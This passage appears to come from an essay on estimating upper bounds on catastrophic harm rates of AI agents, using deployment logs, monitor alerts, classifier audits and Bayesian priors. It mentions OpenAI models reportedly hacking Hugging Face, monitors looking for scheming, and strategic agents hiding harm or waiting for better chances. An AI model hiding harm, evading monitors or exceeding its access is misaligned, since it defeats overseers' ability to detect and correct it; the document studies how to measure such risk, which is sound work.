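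Averages also hide the cases that matter most. A cluster of 10,000 calls rated 1 and a single call rated 10 has a mean risk of 1.0009. One cluster in the study, sending meeting reminders, has a mean risk of 1.7 and a mean autonomy of 7.6. An agent that could have emailed a whole city unchecked might be in that cluster without visibly raising its mean risk. An unusual use, such as one electricity company using an agent to switch substations on and off, might not appear in any published cluster, because Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers.

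### Actions taken and actions available

More fundamentally, Anthropic's 0.8% figure describes what agents did, whereas a count of opportunities depends on what they could have done. If an agent has permission to delete a hospital's only copy of its patient records but only reads one file, a search for irreversible actions will miss the run.

Such a search also finds many harmless actions, such as most emails to customers. Including them makes the count too high, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the opportunities that the search misses.

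An assessor would do better to start from the agent's permissions than from its actions. For each run, a product's developer can often recover which tools the agent had, which credentials were loaded, whether it could reach the internet and which commands needed approval. Ordinary software can filter runs on most of these facts without interpreting the text. Someone then has to work out how bad the worst available action would have been for far fewer runs.

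A company that only supplies the model has less information. It may see that an agent could call a tool named "update record" without knowing whether the tool changes a practice table or a national pension register. The API traffic also wouldn't show whether there is a later reviewer or a backup that the customer restores every night.

Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. Claude could consider earlier steps that appeared in the conversation history, but not later steps or work that a customer had divided among several agents. One agent might look up a password, a second might open a connection, and a third might copy a list of names. Each call would look routine, so a count of dangerous calls would be zero even if the three agents together stole a company's customer data.

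Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to products that make many calls per run. If the logs contain 1,000 coding runs of 100 calls each and 1,000 payment runs of two calls each, payments are half of the runs but only about 2% of the calls. That weighting is correct for estimating a rate per tool call, but it would badly distort a rate per run, so an assessor who wants a rate per run has to sample runs.

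*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, provides figures for estimating the number of tool calls in a session. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. At roughly 40 actions a session, a billion tool calls would come from 25 million sessions. If one company counted sessions and another counted tool calls, both could report a billion clean interactions even though the first had about forty times as much experience.

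### More autonomy, and different work

The opportunity share in agent traffic is also likely to change over time. Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds that barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that greater trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed as well as better models. The percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

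Even one turn in a thousand can matter here, because a chance to cause serious harm unobserved probably arises more often in 45 minutes of independent work than in 45 seconds. The opportunity share could therefore rise a good deal while the typical turn stays the same.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well for a long programming task, where a bad edit can be found and reversed. It helps less with an irreversible action that takes half a second, because the action is over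 before the user can interrupt.

On the public API, Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude Code stops on its own to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

The type of work also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If chances for serious harm arose only in sessions spent operating software, and in a constant fraction of them, the share of all sessions with such a chance would have grown by half in about six months.

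These figures cover only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent. They exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents that start on a schedule or run inside other software often have nobody watching, so opportunities could well be more frequent in the excluded use. Anyone who takes an estimate of q from a study like this should at least state the dates and the kind of use it covers.

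### Alerts from OpenAI's monitoring

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, looking for signs of misbehaviour. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which covers rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming. The figures predate OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) mentions the hack.

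The 1,000 alerts are not a count of opportunities, although the running example of a billion clean agent runs happens to contain 1,000 opportunities too. An alert records something an agent did. An agent that tries to delete a database without permission may trigger an alert even though it had no opportunity to delete it, while an agent that has permission and leaves the database alone triggers nothing. The number of alerts would therefore be the same whether an agent passed up 50,000 opportunities or never had any.

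Alerts are closer to the numerator of a harm rate than to its denominator, which is the number of opportunities. If "tens of millions" of runs means 20 million, having no alerts at the highest level gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 per million runs, provided the monitor would have caught every case. The bound per opportunity could be almost anything, because the alerts don't show how many runs offered a chance for that kind of misbehaviour.

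The alerts can still help with the count. The company could read the 1,000 conversations to learn which tools, permissions and tasks had brought agents close to causing harm, then search the rest of the log for runs with the same features. Almost none of those runs would have triggered an alert, and many might be opportunities that the agent declined.

### From a billion tool calls to a few opportunities

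Anthropic's percentages allow a rough estimate of how few tool calls carry catastrophic stakes. The table starts with one billion calls and narrows them down step by step. The last two rows are alternatives to each other.

| Tool calls remaining | Number | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000,000 | Chosen as a round total |
| Apparently irreversible | 8,000,000 | Anthropic's 0.8% |
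| Also with no human apparently involved | About 2.2 million | Anthropic's 73%, if the two traits are independent |
| Also with catastrophic stakes, at 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | Assumption |
| Also with catastrophic stakes, at 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | Assumption |

If reviewers found no harm in about 2,000 opportunities, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate per opportunity would be about 0.15%, which would be moderately reassuring for some uses. With about 20 opportunities, the bound would be about 14%, so the result would be compatible with a system that causes a catastrophe in one of every eight opportunities.

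The step from 8 million to 2.2 million assumes that irreversible actions are as likely as other actions to have a human involved. Anthropic reports the two percentages separately, but not the share of calls that are irreversible and have no human involved, so the true figure could in principle be anywhere from zero to 8 million. It may be lower than 2.2 million because a sensible company asks for approval before an agent does something it can't undo, or higher because many irreversible actions are automatic emails that nobody reads first. If irreversible actions had the same human involvement as the simplest tasks in the study, about 1 million would remain, and if they resembled the most complex tasks, about 2.6 million. Anthropic's sample contains about 8,000 apparently irreversible calls, which is more than enough to resolve this uncertainty if the company published the combined figure.

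A human in the loop wouldn't necessarily have stopped the harm. If reviewers would miss one dangerous action in ten, the 5.8 million irreversible calls with a human in the loop would add about 580,000 back to the 2.2 million, raising it by about a quarter. Reducing the total further by multiplying it by the 20% of calls without any apparent safeguard would count some of the same protection twice, because human approval is one of the safeguards behind the 80% figure.

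All of these corrections change the count much less than the last step, which assumes what fraction of irreversible calls could have led to catastrophe. Anthropic's data give no basis for choosing one in 1,000 over one in 100,000, and one in a million would leave about two opportunities. Estimating the fraction would require examining a good sample of irreversible calls, because the stakes of an action depend on the tool, the customer and the day. The last two rows use assumed fractions, so they show how much the count depends on that assumption and should not be used as estimates in a safety claim.

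And because the funnel counts actions instead of permissions, the true number of opportunities could be much larger than 2,000.

It is unclear whether any developer has published a count of opportunities for serious harm. Anthropic's study of tool calls does not include one, and the OpenAI figures in IT Brief UK are counts of runs and alerts. Until a company publishes this count for its own product, outsiders who want to bound the rate of catastrophic behaviour per opportunity have to assume the number of opportunities, which is the most important input.

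### What a sample of a million can miss

Even a random sample of calls as large as Anthropic's would be too small for counting opportunities to cause harms this rare. If 2,000 calls in a billion had catastrophic stakes, a random sample of a million would include two of them on average. If only 20 in the billion did, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any.

The rule of three also applies here. If a kind of opportunity never appears in a million randomly chosen calls, the 95% upper bound on its share of all calls is three in a million. It could therefore still occur 3,000 times in a billion calls, which is more than the larger of the two totals in the funnel. For example, the sample might contain no agent able to shut off a city's water, while the full log could contain 3,000 calls by such agents.

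An assessor would need a random sample of about 150 million calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs 20 times per billion calls. This assumes that calls are independent. If all 20 came from a single customer during one afternoon, a sample drawn customer by customer would probably miss all of them.

At that point the assessor may as well search the entire log. No team of people could read it all, so a program called a classifier would have to label each interaction as an opportunity or not. The classifier would probably be a language model working from the written definition.

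### False flags

Suppose a classifier searches the running example's one billion agent runs, of which 1,000 are opportunities. It catches 90% of the opportunities and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other runs. By most standards that is a very good classifier. It returns

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 900 + 100,000 = 100,900 flags.

Only 900 of the flags, fewer than one in a hundred, mark real opportunities. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are a million ordinary runs for every opportunity. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary run in 1.1 million.

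An assessor who counted all 100,900 flags as opportunities would report a 95% upper bound of 3/100,900, or about 0.003%. The correct bound for 1,000 opportunities is 0.3%, about 100 times higher, and nothing in the log would indicate the error. A worse classifier would make the result look even better, because more false flags would increase n. Anyone judging such a claim should therefore first ask what fraction of the counted opportunities a person has confirmed.

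The same problem could affect Anthropic's percentages. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, about 0.5% of all calls would be false positives, and they would make up most of the 0.8% labelled irreversible. An error of that size would hardly matter for common traits such as human involvement.

One possible correction is to subtract the expected number of false flags. If f is the share of runs flagged, s the share of opportunities that the classifier catches and e the share of other runs that it wrongly flags, then

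f = sq + e(1 − q), so q = (f − e)/(s − e).

With the numbers above, f is 0.0001009, s is 0.9 and e is 0.0001, and the formula correctly gives an opportunity share of one in a million. But this result depends on the tiny difference between f and e. If the true value of e were 0.0001009, less than 1% higher, the same flags would be consistent with no opportunities.

Measuring the false-flag rate e precisely enough would be impractical. The relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root, so the assessor would need to observe about 10,000 false flags to know e to within about 1%. At one false flag per 10,000 runs, that would require labelling about 100 million runs by hand.

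### Auditing the flags

Checking flagged runs takes far less work than sampling from all runs. About one in a million runs contains a real opportunity, but among flagged runs the rate is nearly one in a hundred, so a modest sample of them will contain several.

1. Draw 1,000 of the 100,900 flags at random, and have people check each against the written definition.
2. Suppose nine are real. The best estimate is that 0.9% of all the flags are real, or about 900.
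3. Nine could be a lucky draw, so calculate a lower confidence limit on the real share. This is the share at which an audit would find nine or more only rarely. With "rarely" set at 2.5% of the time, the limit is about 0.41%.
4. Multiply by the number of flags. That gives about 415 real opportunities, or roughly 400.
5. Use this lower figure as n when calculating the bound on the harm rate.

The lower limit is the right one to use because fewer opportunities give a higher, more cautious bound. The rule of three gives a bound of 3/415, or about 0.7%. This is more than twice the bound from a perfect count, but it no longer depends on trusting the classifier.

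However, the 0.7% figure has a combined confidence of only 92.5%, not 95%, because the calculation can now fail in two ways. The audit may have overestimated the number of opportunities, which has a probability of up to 2.5%, or the system may have had an unusually lucky record, for which the rule of three allows 5%. Together, these chances of error add up to as much as 7.5%.

To keep the total at 5%, the assessor must split it between the two estimates. Giving 2.5% to each leaves the audit's limit unchanged and raises the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7, since ln 0.025 is about −3.69. The bound becomes 3.7/415, or about 0.9%. Giving 1% to the audit and 4% to the harm rate produces nearly the same result. The assessor should choose the split before seeing the audit, for the same reason that the definition should be chosen in advance.

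A bigger audit lowers the bound, though with diminishing returns. In the next table, the number of real flags in each case is close to what an assessor would expect to find, and every bound has 95% confidence overall.

| Flags checked by hand | Real ones found | Opportunities the assessor can claim | Upper bound on harm rate per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | About 25 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 9 | About 415 | 0.9% |
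| 10,000 | 89 | About 720 | 0.5% |
| All 100,900 | 900 | 900 | 0.33% |

The last row has no sampling uncertainty, so the whole 5% can be used for the harm rate. At ten minutes a flag, checking 1,000 flags takes about 170 hours. Checking all of them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine years of work for one person.

A second classifier can remove most of the false flags before people check the rest. Suppose it keeps 90% of the flags that mark real opportunities and 1% of the false ones. About 810 real and 1,000 false flags remain. People can check all 1,810 in roughly 300 hours, which gives 810 confirmed opportunities and a bound of 0.37%. This works only if the second classifier can recognise the first one's mistakes, which a copy of the same model probably couldn't.

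The people checking the flags also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly accepted one false flag in 100, an audit of 1,000 flags would turn up about ten false opportunities along with the nine real ones. Counting all nineteen would support a claim of about 1,150 opportunities, more than the log contains, and would lower the bound to about 0.3%. It would make sense to have two people judge each flag separately and to count only the flags both accept. With about nine real cases per thousand, a third person can recheck every accepted flag in a day.

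Privacy may prevent such an audit. Anthropic could not manually inspect the API data behind its study, and it checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. A company in that position could audit its own staff's use or ask customers for permission, but flags from people who agree to an audit are not a random sample of all flags. If the classifier makes more mistakes on traffic that nobody is allowed to read, the corrected count will still be too high. Customers could also audit their own flags and report only the totals, but they would need to apply the same definition and would have little reason to spend weeks on it.

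### Opportunities that the classifier misses

The classifier in the example also misses 100 real opportunities. Leaving them out raises the bound slightly, which is a safe mistake as long as the missed cases resemble the others and no harm in them went unnoticed. But a classifier is most likely to miss kinds of opportunity that its designers didn't foresee, and the bound doesn't apply to those.

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would not help much. Only about one run in ten million is an opportunity, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none, and by the rule of three the full log could still contain as many as 3 million missed opportunities. A better test is to plant runs known to be opportunities and count how many the classifier flags. This test is limited by the planted examples, because the people who write them will overlook some kinds of opportunity.

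To estimate how many opportunities a log contains, an assessor could borrow a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose two classifiers built in different ways search the same log, and people correctly identify which of their finds are real. The first finds 900 real opportunities and the second finds 800, with 720 in common. The second therefore found 80% of the opportunities that the first found. If it also found 80% of all the opportunities in the log, the total is 800/0.8, or 1,000, and the two classifiers together found 980 of them.

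This estimate is too low if both classifiers tend to miss the same cases, because opportunities that neither can recognise do not affect the overlap between their results. Two language models trained on similar text may well share such gaps. So a low estimate of missed opportunities does not prove that the count is complete, though a high one means the search needs improving.

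## Turning the count into a bound on the harm rate

An assessor who has counted n opportunities and found no harm in any of them can replace the rule of three with an exact 95% upper bound on p, the harm rate per opportunity. It is the solution of the equation behind the rule, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The rule of three always gives a higher bound than this formula, so it errs on the safe side.

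| Clean opportunities (n) | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | Over 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% | 0.03% |

A 95% bound of 0.3% means that a system with a higher harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It does not mean that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. To calculate that probability, the assessor also needs a prior belief about the rate.

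Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean opportunities needed to show that the rate is below a chosen limit.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

In the running example, the log of a billion agent runs contains 1,000 opportunities, which is 1,995 fewer than the 2,995 needed to show a harm rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At one opportunity per million runs, the log would need about two billion more runs, all without a harm. The system's true harm rate would also have to be well below one in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were one in 3,000, the system would get through 2,995 opportunities without a harm only 37% of the time.

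Nuclear engineers have run tests of this size. The software in Sizewell B's protection system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). The original requirement was one in 10,000. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this stricter figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down.

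A second line of defence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues describe a car with three sensors that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their misses are independent, the car's estimated chance of failing to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. This reduction depends on the misses being independent, an assumption that would be hard to justify for an AI agent and a monitor built from the same model.

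### When some harms go unnoticed

The formula holds only if reviewers notice every harm. If they notice only a fraction d of harms, each opportunity leads to a recorded harm with probability dp, so the chance of a clean log is (1 − dp)ⁿ and the bound becomes about 3/(dn). If reviewers notice half of the harms, 1,000 clean opportunities count as 500, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. If they notice one in ten, the bound is 3%.

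When n is small, dividing the exact bound by d is more accurate than multiplying n by d first. With ten clean opportunities and d = 0.5, dividing gives a bound of 52%, while putting n = 5 into the exact formula gives 45%.

For a reactor's protection system, d can be close to 1. Bishop and Povyakalo note that each simulated emergency should shut the reactor down, so it is relatively easy to tell whether the system responded correctly. An AI agent that falsifies the result of a safety experiment may leave no such outward sign.

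An assessor can estimate d by planting known harms in a copy of the log and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find all 20 of 20, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on their miss rate, so even a perfect score only supports a lower bound of 86% on d. If the assessor divides the 5% chance of error equally between the two estimates, the lower bound on d falls to 83% and the 3 in the rule of three rises to 3.7. The bound on the harm rate for 1,000 clean opportunities is then 3.7/(0.83 × 1,000), or about 0.44%.

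That calculation holds only if the planted harms are as hard to find as real ones. An accidental deletion usually leaves a customer without data, but a strategic system would try to hide what it had done. An assessor might therefore need one value of d for accidents and a much lower one for deliberate acts, which would give two bounds from the same log.

### Opportunities that are not equally relevant

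The mix of opportunities in a log may differ from the mix in the deployment that the safety claim is about. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much the mix can matter, using the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The classifier's measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, it would be 90.7%.

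Either tester could have found the German figure by re-weighting the results, although Wiesbrock warns that this changes their statistical significance. When no harm has been observed, re-weighting leaves the estimated harm rate at zero but can change the upper bound considerably.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 minor opportunities, just above the severity threshold, and 20 major ones, far above it, and the system caused no harm in any of them. In the deployment of interest, half of the opportunities will be minor and half major. Counting all 10,020 equally would give a bound of 0.03% on the harm rate, which is far too low if the system might behave differently when more is at stake.

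A common correction is a formula Leslie Kish developed for surveys in which some respondents count for more than others. Each logged opportunity gets a weight, w, so that the weighted log has the same mix of minor and major opportunities as the deployment. The minor opportunities share half of the total weight, so each gets 0.5/10,000 = 0.00005. The major ones share the other half, so each gets 0.5/20 = 0.025.

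The weighted estimate of the harm rate is the sum of the weights of the opportunities that ended in harm. If the outcomes are independent and all have the same variance, σ², this estimate has variance σ²Σw². The ordinary average of m equally weighted trials has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m = 1/Σw² or, if the weights do not add up to 1,

m = (Σw)²/Σw².

Here Σw² = 10,000 × 0.00005² + 20 × 0.025² = 0.012525, so the effective sample size is about 80. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3.75%.

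Bishop and Povyakalo derive a more cautious bound that lets each class of opportunity have its own harm rate. Let p₁ be the rate for minor opportunities and p₂ the rate for major ones. The rates that the record does not rule out are those with at least a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p₁)^10,000 × (1 − p₂)^20 ≥ 0.05.

For small rates, taking logarithms turns this into 10,000p₁ + 20p₂ ≤ 3. The harm rate in the deployment is 0.5p₁ + 0.5p₂, and the bound is its largest value under this constraint.

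The limit of 3 is shared between minor and major opportunities. Allocating one unit to minor opportunities raises p₁ by 0.0001 and the deployment's rate by 0.00005. Allocating it to major opportunities raises p₂ by 0.05 and the deployment's rate by 0.025, which is 500 times as much. The worst case therefore allocates all 3 units to major opportunities, so p₁ is zero, p₂ is 3/20 and the deployment's rate is 7.5%.

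This equals 3/40, so the worst-case effective sample size is 40. In general, this sample size is the smallest result of dividing each class's number of clean trials by its share of the deployment. Here the result is 10,000/0.5 = 20,000 for minor opportunities and 20/0.5 = 40 for major ones.

The largest sample from the log that matches the deployment's mix also has 40 opportunities. It contains all 20 major opportunities and 20 minor ones, and leaves out the other 9,980 minor ones.

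At 95% confidence, the shortcut works only if the class that sets the bound has at least three trials. Suppose 19 of the 20 major opportunities involved databases and one involved a power grid, and each kind makes up a quarter of the deployment. One trial without harm rules out very little, so the exact worst-case bound rises from 7% to about 24%, and the power grid accounts for nearly all of that 24%.

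### Why Kish's figure is only a heuristic

A safety claim based on this log should use a count of 40, not 80. Consider a system that never causes harm at minor opportunities but does so at 7.5% of major ones. Its harm rate in the deployment is 3.75%, which equals the bound from Kish's formula. The chance that it does no harm in the 20 major opportunities is 0.925²⁰, or 21%. A valid 95% bound would require that chance to be at most 5%.

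The derivation wrongly assumes that every outcome has the same variance. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives a more general form of the assumption, that the squared deviations from the average are unrelated to the weights. When each outcome is either harm or no harm, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the harm rate, so for small rates equal variances mean equal harm rates. But if minor and major opportunities had the same harm rate, the weights would be unnecessary and all 10,020 trials would count in full. Kish's figure of 80 is therefore too low if the rates are equal and too high if they may differ.

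The formula has the same weakness in importance sampling, a method that draws samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) points out that the usual estimate of effective sample size ignores the quantity being averaged, although the true value depends on it. Kish's formula would give 80 for any harm, from data theft to sabotage. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), the assumptions behind the formula are unrealistic even in toy examples. A log with some harms would allow a rough check of whether the variances differ between classes, but a clean log doesn't, because its observed variance is zero in every class.

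Bishop and Povyakalo show how large the error can be. They consider 3,000 clean tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the true 95% bound rises from 0.1% to 4.0%. An earlier formula by the engineer Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which is algebraically the same as dividing 3 by Kish's figure, gives 0.6%. (They print 0.2%, apparently because the factor of 3 was left out.)

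Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they compare death rates between populations of different ages. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* explains that exact intervals exist for plain counts of deaths, but none is known for age-adjusted rates, which are weighted sums of counts. Only one approximate method has kept its stated coverage in every setting researchers have tried, and its intervals are often too wide. To get reliable coverage, an assessor with a clean log also has to accept a bound on the harm rate that may be higher than necessary.

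The best remedy is to add trials to the class with the fewest. In the five-class example, 300 extra tests of the rare demand would hold the bound at 0.22%. In the AI log, 80 more major opportunities without harm would lower the worst-case bound from 7.5% to 1.5%, but another million minor ones would not lower it.

### Starting from a prior belief

The bounds so far use only the log. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about p before seeing the log, and updates it using the log. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), because it makes the update simple. A run of n clean trials multiplies the density by (1 − p)ⁿ, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. The probability of harm at the next opportunity is the posterior's mean, a/(a + b + n).

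With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so it treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), which is why Werling and colleagues assign a failure probability of 1/1,002 to the sensor that missed nobody in 1,000 encounters. The 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), as if the log contained one more clean trial. For the same reason, Bishop and colleagues need 4,602 clean demands instead of 4,603 for 99% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

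A Beta(1, b) prior has the same effect as adding b hypothetical clean trials to the data. The next table shows how much this changes the 95% upper limit on p.

| Prior | Before any trials | After 10 clean opportunities | After 1,000 clean opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 24% | 0.30% |
| Beta(1, 100) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.027% |

After the same ten clean opportunities, the most and least trusting assessors have limits that differ by a factor of nearly 800. After 1,000, the factor is still 11. Anyone who bases a safety claim on a Bayesian limit should therefore state how many imaginary trials the prior contributed. If these outnumber the real trials, the limit depends more on the assessor's prior belief than on the log.

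Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors avoid claiming more prior knowledge than they have. In the method Bishop and colleagues introduced, an expert states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05%. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.05% and the remaining 10% on certain failure, so the expert has to accept a failure probability of about 10% for the next demand. A single clean demand rules out certain failure, so the worst prior then puts that 10% on a lower rate. The method finds the rate that makes the failure probability for the next demand highest. This is an intermediate rate, because the clean record would nearly rule out a very high one, and a very low one would add little to the failure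 probability.

The table gives the resulting worst-case probability of failure on the next demand. For the last column, the expert also gives a 50% probability that the system cannot fail.

| Clean demands | 90% confident of a rate below 0.05% | 99% confident | 90% confident, with a 50% chance of perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% | 0.061% |
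| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.019% |

In the first two columns, the figure never falls below 0.05%, however long the clean record, because the expert said nothing about lower rates. The last column has no such floor because it allows some probability that the rate is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend that belief for a very simple system with some formal proof of correctness. A large language model is neither simple nor formally verified, so the last column probably does not apply to it.

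Even 90% confidence in a rate below one in 2,000 would be hard to justify for a new AI model. If the expert were 90% confident only that p is below 1%, the same method would give an average rate of 11% before any trials, 1.4% after ten clean opportunities and 1.04% after 100. The last two figures are much lower than the 26% and 3% in the first table of bounds, partly because they are averages instead of upper limits, but mainly because the expert was already fairly sure that the system was safe.

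A more cautious treatment of the prior can also greatly increase the amount of data needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor uses that prior only to set the total probability in each of three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the number needed rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide.

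The worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another, so an assessor can't forecast the next thousand opportunities by compounding the worst-case probability of harm at the next one. That forecast needs a separate calculation with its own worst prior.

The method can also account for doubt about whether the trials were independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this for records without failures. Such doubt is worth including because agents often repeat nearly identical tasks, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly.

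### The same record as a likelihood ratio

Two people with different priors can still agree on how much a clean record should change their odds between two hypotheses. That amount is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A system that never causes the harm is certain to have a clean record over 100 opportunities. A system that causes it 1% of the time has a clean record with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. The record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the harmless system by 1/0.366, or about 2.7.

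That is weak evidence. Someone who initially thought the two systems equally likely would now give the harmless one a probability of 73%. Someone who initially gave the dangerous one a probability of 10% would still give it about 4%.

| Clean opportunities | Against a 10% harm rate | Against a 1% harm rate | Against a 0.1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
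| 1,000 | Over 10⁴⁵ | 23,000 | 2.7 |

For small harm rates, the factor is close to e^(np), where np is the number of harms the dangerous system would be expected to cause. The factor is about 2.7 if that number is one and about 20 if it is three. It is exactly 20 at the 95% upper bound, because a system with that harm rate has a one in twenty chance of producing a clean record.

Imperfect detection weakens the evidence here too. If reviewers would notice only half of the harms, the factor for 100 opportunities and a 1% harm rate falls from 2.7 to about 1.65. If the dangerous system would have let all 100 opportunities pass because it was waiting for a better one, the factor is 1 and the record does not favour either hypothesis.

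### Errors to look for

A reviewer can often find the most serious error in a claimed 95% bound by dividing 3 by the bound, which gives approximately the n that the developer used. If a company claims that its agent causes a certain harm in fewer than three in a billion cases, n was about a billion, which is probably the total number of runs. In that case the bound applies per run, not per opportunity.

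If n is the number of alerts, the bound has no clear meaning, because alerts leave out the chances to cause harm that the agent passed up. Suppose a company reviewed 3,000 alerts, found no serious harm, and claimed a harm rate below 0.1%. It could double n by making its monitor more sensitive, which would halve the claimed bound even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

Changes to the definition of an opportunity are harder to detect because they don't show up in the calculation. A reviewer should ask for a dated copy of the definition and the results under each version. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their test of age-estimation software. They set the threshold after the test, at a level where the software makes no mistakes with under-age customers, and note that this can make the software look more reliable than a threshold fixed beforehand would. They suggest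 that developers could specify the threshold in advance, but only with a clear procedure for what happens after a failed test.

Developers can also get a clean record by fixing the system after a harm and restarting the count. A new model version needs its own count, but the earlier harm is still a reason for doubt because the fix may not have worked. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. Under the uniform prior, one failure then roughly doubles the number of demands needed for a 99% chance of 46 further successes, from 4,602 to about 9,200.

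Finally, a developer that gives no figure for d has assumed that detection was perfect. The reviewer should ask how many planted harms the developer's checks caught, and whether any of the planted harms resembled harm that a system was trying to hide. Without such a test, 3/n bounds only dp, the rate of harm that the checks would catch.

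## Projecting the record to deployments with wider access

A developer with a clean log can bound the risk of harm in future runs without counting opportunities, provided that the system, its safeguards and its traffic mix (the proportions in which different kinds of interaction occur, including opportunities) all stay the same. Each future agent run is then like a random draw from the pool that produced the log, and it ends in harm with some fixed probability r, which equals q × p. After N clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/N on r, and the developer doesn't need to know q or p to use it.

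The reply is correct. Using the total also saves a lot of work, because it requires no definition of an opportunity, no classifier and no audit. It covers unforeseen kinds of opportunity, and even a strategic system that is waiting for a better chance, as long as such chances keep arising at the same rate. A developer who does not plan to change a product, and is making a claim only about the total number of harms, should use N.

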